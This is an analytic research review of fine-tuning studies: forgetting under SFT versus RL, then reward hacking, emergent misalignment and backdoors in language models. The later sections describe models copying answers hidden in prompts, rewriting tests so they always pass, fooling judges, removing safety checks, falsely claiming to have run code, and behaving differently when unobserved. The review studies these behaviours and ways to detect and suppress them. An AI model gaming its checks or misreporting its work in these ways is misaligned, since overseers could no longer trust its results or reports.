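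Two further tests on the small network suggest that the training labels matter more than the algorithm. SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL forgot less than RL did. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched that network's trade-off. On the chemistry task, RL that rewards right answers and ignores wrong ones did about as well as GRPO. This method amounts to SFT on the model's own right answers. SimPO, which learns from right and wrong answers written by other models, behaved like SFT.

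### Does RL find the nearest solution?

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Among all models that always answer correctly, the one nearest the starting model in KL divergence keeps the ratio between them, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its divergence from the starting model is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A model trained on demonstrations that always use B is also always correct, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

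*RL's Razor* includes a proof that RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the nearest solution. The proof assumes that every step fits the reweighted answers exactly, and that the model belongs to a convenient mathematical family, which neural networks in general do not. A real policy-gradient step is not an exact fit. If every answer had its own adjustable logit, the expected gradient on the logit of answer y would be

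π(y)·(R(y) − J)

where J is the current success rate. The logit of A would at first rise four times as fast as that of B, which pushes the ratio beyond 4 to 1.

The paper extends the proof to inexact steps whose errors have a finite sum, but the result can't hold in general. If one bad step turned the 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5 and 0.5, nothing would correct it, because both mixtures earn full reward. So RL favours answers that were already likely under the model, which usually keeps the KL well below that of arbitrary demonstrations, but it may not reach the minimum KL. This fits the result that SFT on the best possible labels forgot less than RL, and also the loss of variety that lowers pass@256.

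### SFT with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that SFT need not cause forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. A gentler setting scored 1.0 point lower on tool use than the best setting for that task, but 9.3 points higher on older abilities. With Llama-3.1-8B and general-knowledge questions, gentler SFT matched GRPO on the new task and caused almost no forgetting.

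They also compared SFT with self-distillation (SDFT), an on-policy method that uses the same demonstrations. In SDFT, a copy of the model sees the demonstration in its prompt and grades each token of the answer that the model itself wrote. Except in the second row, they picked the setting with the best sum of new-task gain and change in older abilities:

| New task | Method | Gain, points | Loss of older abilities, points |
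|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | SFT, chosen for gain alone | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On-policy training still had an advantage on the bar exam. With the loss limited to 3 points, SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3.

The chemistry result conflicts with *RL's Razor*, which reports a steep trade-off for SFT on the same task with the same 7-billion-weight model. Poor tuning is not an obvious explanation, because *RL's Razor* also varied the learning rate and batch size, although it tried no SFT learning rate below 10⁻⁵. The two groups used different sets of older tests and may have used different demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the demonstrations could matter. After SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B-IT showed forgetting on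 far more tests than Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own answers were presumably closer to the teacher's.

If gentler SFT also keeps KL low, KL could still predict forgetting even though on-policy training isn't needed to avoid it. Weight distance again predicted forgetting poorly. Joshi and colleagues tracked it with three norms and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and those that did not.

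### Equal KL, unequal losses

KL has exceptions too. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B on 2.8 million translation pairs and then tested it on competition mathematics, programming and other reasoning. They trained different parts of the model, or added a KL penalty of varying strength:

| What training changed | KL | Change in translation score | Change in general abilities |
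|---|---|---|---|
| Strong KL penalty | 0.05 | −1.1 | −3.4 |
| Medium KL penalty | 0.09 | −0.2 | −11.0 |
| Bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −10.0 | −3.1 |
| LoRA | 0.11 | −6.3 | −7.7 |
| Bottom 4 and top 8 layers | 0.12 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| Bottom 4 and top 16 layers | 0.22 | +5.6 | −3.4 |
| Weak KL penalty | 0.23 | −0.3 | −23.6 |
| All weights | 0.32 | −5.0 | −37.8 |

The translation column covers translation from four languages. At a KL of about 0.1, the change in general abilities ranges from −11.0 to +0.1.

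Yuan and colleagues explain this through direction. For a small step along a direction u with a fixed KL, the improvement on the new task is proportional to

−gᵀu / √(uᵀFu)

where g is the gradient of the task's loss and F the Fisher information. They call this ratio directional efficiency. It measures the gain on the new task for a given change in outputs, but not which old abilities the change damages. Their subtitle says that only direction matters, which goes too far. In the three runs with a KL penalty, general abilities fell further as the KL rose, and the same happened when more of the top layers were trainable.

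The table does not directly test the curve in *RL's Razor*, because all the runs were SFT and the KL is defined over general inputs instead of the new task. The training data also contained answers without reasoning, while the tests need long reasoning. An update that makes the model cut its reasoning short could change few next-token predictions on average and still sharply lower the scores.

### Evolution strategies move much further

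Evolution strategies (ES) train a model by random search, without gradients. At each step, the program makes N copies of the model, adds random noise εᵢ to all the weights of copy i, and scores the copies on the task. It then changes the weights θ by an average of the noise, weighted by score:

θ ← θ + (α/N)·Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which copy i beat the average, and α is the step size. The update adds the noise from copies that scored above average and subtracts the noise from those that scored below it.

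Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained the model on four tasks in a row: Countdown number puzzles, mathematics, chemistry, and yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ). Each task had 200 training prompts. The scores are averages over three seeds, right after training on the task and at the end of the sequence:

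| Task | ES, after its own stage | ES, at the end | GRPO, after its own stage | GRPO, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 74.5 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Mathematics | 71.7 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 74.3 |
| Chemistry | 74.9 | 73.8 | 64.5 | 66.1 |
| BoolQ | 87.5 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

ES learned about as well as GRPO but lost almost 10 points on Countdown, with large differences between seeds. In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, the Countdown score fell from 37.4 to 20.3 with ES and rose from 37.8 to 40.3 with GRPO. Results were mixed for abilities outside the sequence. The Qwen model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 77.5 to 73.8 with ES and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On instruction following, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

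ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO, and nearly all of that distance is a random walk. If the scores were unrelated to the noise, the expected squared distance after T steps in a model with d weights would be

α²Td/N

With these settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), the distance should be 86.6 after the first task's 100 steps and 173.2 after all 400 steps. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. Using four times as many copies per step would halve the random part, so the distance mostly reflects the settings rather than how much the model learned.

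They also tested models whose weights lie on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions. Accuracy on the four tasks stayed close to or above a linear interpolation between the endpoints' accuracies, so no barrier separates the two solutions. Moving along this line from ES to GRPO removes almost all of the ES displacement, so the tasks evidently didn't need most of it. The displacement still wasn't harmless, given the drop on MMLU. ES also changed the outputs on the other three tasks 0.53 times as much as on the task being trained, compared with 0.23 for GRPO, though the ES figure varied widely between seeds.

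The ES update is about 90 times as long as the GRPO update, but their cosine is only about 10⁻⁴, so the ES update's component along the GRPO update is about 1% of the GRPO update's length. The ES solution is therefore not the GRPO update plus noise. Either ES found other useful directions, or most of the GRPO update is unnecessary too.

Distance is a very poor guide to behaviour when the methods differ this much. By the end of training, the squared distance was about 8,800 times as large for ES as for GRPO, but the KL from the starting model on Countdown was 0.55 nats for ES and 0.44 nats for GRPO. This is to be expected given the high leverage of RL updates.

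### Six losses on the same answers

Nikolich and colleagues compared different losses on a fixed dataset. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four answers to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these answers using LoRA on its attention matrices. RFT is SFT on only the correct answers, and RIFT weights answers by reward. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. Offline GRPO applies advantages to the stored answers, and DPO compares correct answers with wrong ones.

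The updates from SFT, RFT and RIFT pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.98. The cosine with SFT was about 0.74 for offline GRPO, 0.57 for DFT and 0.06 for DPO. It was 0.025 for ordinary GRPO, where the model generates its own answers.

The data may account for some of this agreement. DPO trained on only about 1,800 pairs. If those were all the pairs available, few problems had both a right and a wrong answer, and dropping the wrong answers changed little. Offline GRPO would then also resemble SFT. It adds 0.1 to every advantage, so when all four answers to a problem get the same reward, each has an advantage of 0.1, which is SFT at a tenth of the strength.

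The learning rate also changes the update's direction. Raising it tenfold made the update only three times as long and gave it a cosine of about 0.55 with the original. DPO ran at a tenth of the learning rate of the other offline losses, which may explain part of its difference from them. The seed is a less likely explanation. SFT updates from two different seeds can be nearly perpendicular, but their leading output directions still agree, whereas the leading output directions of DPO and the SFT group had an average cosine of only 0.11.

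The accuracy results are mostly about forgetting, because the untrained model already solved 94.0% of GSM8K:

| Training | GSM8K | Length of the update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | – |
| SFT | 87.6 | about 2.8 |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3 | not given |
| DPO | 94.2 | about 13 times shorter than SFT |
| GRPO on the model's own answers | 93.7 | 0.30 |

No method clearly improved on the starting model. SFT and offline GRPO made it worse, and the short updates left its performance about the same. DPO did no harm even though it trained on another model's answers, so on-policy data is not the only way to preserve an ability. But DPO also changed the model least and used much less data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training so little. The comparison with GRPO has a similar problem, because the paper gives two different learning rates for that run.

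### RL on one subject after another

Later RL training can also undo gains from earlier RL training. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. The code score fell by about 2 points over the later stages.

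Comparing gradients gave no warning. When the researchers trained on all four subjects together, the gradients for mathematics and question answering had a cosine close to zero throughout. But a later update δ changes the mathematics loss by about

gᵀδ + ½·δᵀHδ

where g and H are the loss's first and second derivatives. Once training on mathematics has converged, g is small. The second term can then do most of the damage, and the cosine between gradients does not measure it.

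The interference was more visible in individual hidden units. The researchers compared the 10% of units that training on each subject changed most, and found a Jaccard index below 0.19 for every pair of subjects. They call this weak overlap, although two random sets of that size would give only 0.05. The units most active in mathematics and in question answering overlapped far more, at 0.52. Among units that both subjects changed, code and mathematics mostly changed them in the same direction. Mathematics and question answering changed them in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21.

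They then reset selected units to their values from before the question-answering stage. They chose units that were active in both subjects, that had changed a lot during the question-answering stage, and that training on the two subjects had pushed in conflicting directions. Resetting 1.3% of the units recovered 20% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while resetting a random 1.3% recovered none. Resetting a larger selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. The paper gives no random control for the larger selection, and every result comes from a single run.

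Interference also depends on what the model has already learned. RL on question answering raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 55.3 when it started from the untrained model, but lowered the score when it came after training on mathematics. RL on code alone raised the untrained model's mathematics score to 59.6, so much of the mathematics gain may come from a general habit, such as finishing an answer within the length limit, that training on several subjects can build or disrupt.

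Other runs show milder interference. *CARE-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, and the model lost 1.9 of the 9.9 points it had gained in instruction following. Interference also occurred when *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained a model on four subjects at once. That model did worse than models trained on a single subject, most clearly in mathematics, chat and instruction following.

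### Suppressed or erased

A lower score does not prove that a model has lost an ability. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, briefly training on mathematics again at the end of the sequence raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, almost its earlier peak, and changed scores in the other subjects by less than a point. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied transformers pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning on text without some of the grammar's rules quickly suppressed the old behaviour, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer training.

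The suppression can be concentrated in a small part of the update. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) removed the strongest singular direction, which held about 15% of the squared norm, from each matrix's update while OLMo-2-1B was learning new facts. The model then recalled old facts about as well as before fine-tuning, but recalled fewer of the new ones. Removing a random rank-1 matrix of the same norm made no difference. The leading direction of a fine-tuning update can therefore account for much of the forgetting and some of the learning. This may be related to the losses that other groups saw after keeping only that direction and enlarging it.

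Restoring lost abilities doesn't require reversing the earlier weight changes either. In models trained with SFT and then RL, Qi and colleagues found the two updates nearly perpendicular, with only a slight reversal. The RL update was far too small to cancel the SFT update. If RL restores abilities that SFT weakened, it must do so with a small change in a mostly new direction.

### What unmatched comparisons can support

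The evidence supports the view that typical RL causes less forgetting than typical SFT, but it doesn't show that RL itself protects old abilities. The two usually differ in learning rate, in the source of the answers and in how far the weights move, and experiments that changed SFT's labels or settings removed much of the gap. The bar-exam result is the best evidence here that on-policy training helps beyond careful tuning, because both methods used the same demonstrations and had their settings tuned separately, though it concerns self-distillation rather than RL.

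KL on the new task is the best-supported predictor of forgetting, while weight distance is useful at most for comparing runs of the same method with similar settings. A better test would be to train the same starting model on either its own correct answers or a teacher's, using either SFT or a policy-gradient loss, with several learning rates for each combination, and then compare only checkpoints with equal scores on the new task and equal KL. If the checkpoints still differed in older abilities, the difference would have to come from which outputs changed, and the weights might help identify those outputs.

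## Reward hacking and other unwanted behaviour in the weights

In reward hacking, the training signal rewards the unwanted behaviour. A policy gradient reinforces a high-scoring answer whether the model solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the test. The update has the same form in both cases, so hacking can be detected in the weights only if it moves them in directions that learning to solve the problem does not.

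### The leading direction during a hack

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* looked for such directions in RL runs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The prompt for each of the 24,379 mathematics problems contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. The researchers compared a run with reward hacking to a clean run without it. For each weight matrix, they computed the cosine between the leading output directions of the update after 20 steps and after 80 steps.

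The cosine, averaged over layers, was about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.6 in the hacking run, or rotations of roughly 37 and 53 degrees. In the hacking run's worst layers, it sometimes fell below 0.1. Using the top five directions instead of one lowered the figures slightly for both runs, but a clear gap remained.

The timing makes it hard to tell whether the rotation causes the hacking or results from it. In ordinary RL with this loophole, the training reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, so the second measurement was taken after hacking had taken over. Once a model switches from solving problems to copying answers, its gradients change, which will probably rotate the leading direction. A run without hacking that switched from mathematics to code might rotate just as much. The leading direction of an RL update is also easy to rotate, because it often accounts for only slightly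 more of the update than the next direction. Measuring the direction every few steps would show whether the rotation starts before the copying.

### Projecting gradients onto trusted directions

The researchers then tried to hold the direction in place. They ran a few steps of supervised training on clean data and computed the SVD of the resulting update. During RL, they replaced each matrix's gradient G with

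G′ = U·Λ·Uᵀ·G

The columns of U are the top K output directions of the clean update. Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its singular value divided by the sum of all K singular values, so singular values of 3 and 1 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The projection restricts which output directions a step can change but does not restrict the input directions.

The true reward here is the score on problems without the loophole. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training towards flat regions of the loss.

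| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The effect is large, but at the higher ranks it may be only a delay. The researchers describe the runs with K = 5 and K = 10 as free of hacking until about step 200. The table covers two epochs, which is about 190 steps by their batch settings, so it ends just before that point. The run with K = 1 had not reached the hacking level after 400 steps.

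### Trusted directions or just fewer directions

The paper reports no control that projects the gradient onto a random subspace of the same rank, so any restriction of the gradient might produce the same benefit. A model that learns more slowly will also learn to exploit the loophole later. The table also omits the untrained model. If that model already scored about 0.5, a run that barely changed it would look much like the projected runs.

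A result from supervised training makes this concern more serious. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice until 26.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient that lay in a few directions linked to a reckless persona, the rate fell to 11.5%, although training along those directions would be expected to raise it. The model also learned the bad advice less well, so confining a gradient to a few directions can weaken whatever the training teaches.

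It is also unclear how closely the projected runs followed the trusted directions. If they used AdamW, its separate step size for each parameter would have altered the projected gradient. With K = 1, the update would keep little more than the signs of the trusted direction's entries, which typically leaves a cosine of about 0.8 with that direction. With larger K, AdamW can also move the update out of the subspace. Projecting AdamW's step instead of the gradient would avoid both problems.

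The trusted directions come from supervised training, but the drift measurements concern RL. Nikolich and colleagues found SFT and GRPO updates almost perpendicular, so the two sets of directions may overlap little. A good test would compare clean supervised directions, clean RL directions, the hacking run's own directions and random ones, with learning rates set so that honest learning is equally fast in each case. It should also cover more than one small model and more than one loophole.

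### Why some hacks spread

Two other RL studies directly change a possible cause of hacking. In the first, *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) allowed two models with 3 and 4 billion weights to rewrite the tests that scored their code. The models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then spent about 15 training steps trying to solve the problems, then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with a version that always passed. When the problems were easier, the 4-billion-weight model kept solving them and never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step, both models returned to hacking sooner, so hacking took over when honest answers earned too little reward.

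In the second, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Under exact gradient training, the log-probability of answer y to problem x changes at the rate

(1/N) · Σ over x′ of Cov[ r(x′, y′), ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′) ]

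where r is the reward and the covariance runs over the model's answers y′ to problem x′. The second term inside the covariance is the overlap between two gradients. If a wrong answer has similar gradients on every problem, each problem that accepts it pushes it up everywhere, and each problem that rejects it pushes it down everywhere.

In the simplest case, the net push from the other problems is proportional to u − V, where u is the share of problems on which the wrong answer passes the check and V is the share of the model's answers that pass. With V at 0.5, u − V is +0.5 for a wrong answer that passes on every problem and −0.48 for one that passes on only one problem in 64.

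Before RL, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After RL, 2.5% were wrong when each problem had its own wrong answer, and 16.0% when all problems shared one. Much of the rise to 16.0% came from a single seed, and the median was 11%, below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, however, all ten seeds ended well above 12.8%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference, as the formula predicts.

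Copying a disguised answer is probably the kind of hack that spreads, because the same habit works on every prompt. If so, the drift in the leading direction may simply reflect gradients that point the same way for all the prompts. The experiment is also useful for repairing checkers. Two repairs that removed equally many errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on whether the model repeated the errors across problems.

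### Penalising steep rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrict the slope of the reward instead of the update's direction. They maximise

J − γ·‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Their reasoning is that the true reward should be similar for similar answers. If the measured reward jumps between two similar answers, it must be wrong about at least one of them, so steep peaks are suspicious. The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space with bell-shaped noise, which text is not.

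Estimating the penalty requires computing one more gradient, at slightly shifted weights. In one experiment, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, using either a rule or a small language model to judge the answers. These are the true accuracies:

| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
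|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| RL, no penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| RL, KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| RL, gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as this began.

In the loophole experiment, by contrast, gradient regularization only delayed the collapse. This could be because a perfect hack is flat, since once every answer earns full reward there is no gradient left to penalise. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour flat but wrong solutions, although they did not observe this. Copying an answer from the prompt seems to be such a solution, because it works however the model words the rest of its response. A poorly chosen penalty strength could also explain the failure.

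### Detecting a hack from gradients or activations

Individual answers may be easier to classify than whole updates. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used the same mathematics loophole, a similar one in coding problems, and multiple-choice logic questions that a model can guess. For each answer, they computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to small LoRA adapters in five layers, then compressed this gradient into a fingerprint with a random projection. They sorted the fingerprints into two clusters and had a strong model inspect 16 answers near the centre of each to decide which cluster represented reward hacking.

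On logic and code, the method had an F1 score of around 80%, compared with about 60% for the better of two text-based methods. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught. It also depends on how common hacking is, so flagging every answer would score 80% if two thirds of them were hacks. On mathematics, the fingerprints caught hacking before it dominated. At that stage, the text-based methods reached at most 53%. Performance fell once more than 90% of the answers were hacks, because the clustering favours groups of similar size.

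Wu and Tang used activations instead. They found a "shortcut" direction from pairs of everyday sentences unrelated to code. The strength of an answer's activations along this direction distinguished hacking answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57. RL barely changed the shortcut direction, and its cosine similarity to the original stayed at or above 0.99. The hacking models apparently made more use of a concept they already had. This is compatible with drift in the weights, because an update can change how often a model uses a direction without changing the direction.

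### From narrow training to broad misalignment

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave much more widely. Researchers first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, when supervised training on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that RL can cause it too. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini became broadly misaligned after RL with graders that rewarded bad advice or insecure code, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training.

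Reward hacking had a milder effect. A model in the o3-mini family learned through RL to cheat on about 80% of its programming tests, yet it scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Compared with a version trained under a stricter grader, it more often claimed to have used tools it did not have and more often removed safety checks that blocked its task, but it did not invent more facts.

The evidence about the model's internals comes from supervised training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million directions and found one that was active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better. The direction was also more active after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking. They did not measure it in o3-mini, so it is unknown whether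 RL on hackable tests activates the same persona.

A very simple weight change can produce emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) induced it through supervised training of a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recount. The adapter acts like a fixed vector added to the layer's output, with a strength that varies from token to token.

A low-rank change can still be strong. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a scaling constant of 256 for its rank-1 adapter and 64 for its rank-32 adapters. With the usual division by rank, the rank-1 update is multiplied by 256 and the rank-32 updates by 2. As with the rank-1 part of an RL update, a change in one direction is enough to alter behaviour if it is strong enough.

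Fine-tuning on different narrow datasets also seems to have a common effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. All three came to favour a fixed set of misaligned answers by similar amounts, even though the medical model had written those answers. Nadaf found that fine-tuning shifted the activations of three such models in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

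### Why removing the direction from the weights fails

Nadaf extracted persona directions from the model before any harmful training, then removed them in different ways during supervised fine-tuning on bad advice:

| Intervention during training | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove persona directions from activations | 0.0% | 27.7% with no intervention |
| Remove random directions from activations | 27.5% | 27.7% with no intervention |
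| Remove persona directions from weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% with no intervention |

The random control makes this much stronger causal evidence than the drift experiment provides. However, the successful intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all, so it may have removed the ability to play a bad character rather than misalignment specifically.

The weight version probably failed because it blocked only a few of the thousands of directions a matrix can write to, and later layers can turn changes in other directions into the same persona. Trusted-direction projection instead blocks all but a few directions. Subtracting the persona component from the weights afterwards also left the misalignment in place, because that component made up only 0.3% of the weight change.

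The direction of the first training step did not reliably predict misalignment either. Nadaf measured how much one step raises the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. A step on insecure code raised it more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. But the cosine with this change was higher for ordinary chat data (0.023) than for insecure code (0.019), and higher still for insecure code with scrambled pairings (0.032). After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than those trained on the teaching version.

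### Monitoring with the update's singular vectors

The weights have proved more useful for detecting a planted behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025, *Watch the Weights*) compute the SVD of the update for two matrices in each block and keep the top 20 output directions of each. Their program, WeightWatch, records the highest and lowest cosine between the model's activations and each direction while the model handles ordinary traffic. It then flags any input that produces a cosine outside the recorded range.

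If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low for a given direction is at most 2/n. The chance of a false alarm on any of t directions is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 blocks has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

They tested models with a backdoor, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger, and models trained to "unlearn" a topic:

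| Models | Inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four trigger types | 97–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, multiple triggers | 27% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, full supervised training | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, RL with PPO, five models | 99.7% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned topics, three models | 34–89% | 0.7–1.8% |

Only the PPO row here covers RL from a reward. In one of those models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a monitor that watched only the strongest direction would have missed it. The 27% figure is probably due to trigger words such as "2024" being common in the ordinary traffic, which widened the normal range.

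WeightWatch can also help an auditor look for unknown behaviours by showing which conversations produce the most extreme values. It showed that Qwen2.5 tended to use emoji, which later tests confirmed. But this works only if the conversations include the behaviour, so it can't reveal a backdoor if none of them contain the trigger. It also missed some training content. None of the directions appeared to be about politics, although political topics made up 2% to 4% of the OLMo data sampled.

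### Asking the model, or training it a little more

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own updates. They used supervised training to make 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which gave the model a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. They then trained one more adapter to name the topic when added to any of these models. On 100 new cases, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions. The score was still at least 4.58 when the secret code was an invisible character that had not appeared in training.

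The method also worked on adapters of higher rank and, less reliably, on full updates. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories a model had learned, and vice versa. Goel and colleagues did not test RL updates, which spread across many more directions than a rank-1 adapter.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a model for a suspected behaviour without an earlier version of its weights. The model is briefly trained on examples that openly show the behaviour, while only a random subset of its trainable weights is updated, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it with fewer weights than one that doesn't. The test can only tell the two apart at intermediate fractions, because no model learns the behaviour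 when too few weights are updated and every model learns it when too many are.

In five pairs of 8-billion-parameter models, one model in each pair had a behaviour that appeared only when the prompt suggested nobody was checking. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two models, but the training test succeeded. The test also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. For this behaviour, training 5% of an adapter's weights produced 64% of the effect of training all of them, but it produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs.

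That comparison is hard to interpret because safety training probably opposes drug recommendations much more strongly than false claims about code. Slow learning could therefore mean resistance to a behaviour rather than its absence. The test also failed for laziness. None of the five models with hidden behaviours learned it well when only 5% of the weights were trained, not even the model that already had it. The range of fractions at which the test is useful probably also depends on the learning rate, since Adewuyi and colleagues could match full training with only 1% of the weights by raising that rate. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit, where the auditor would first have to guess which behaviour to look for.
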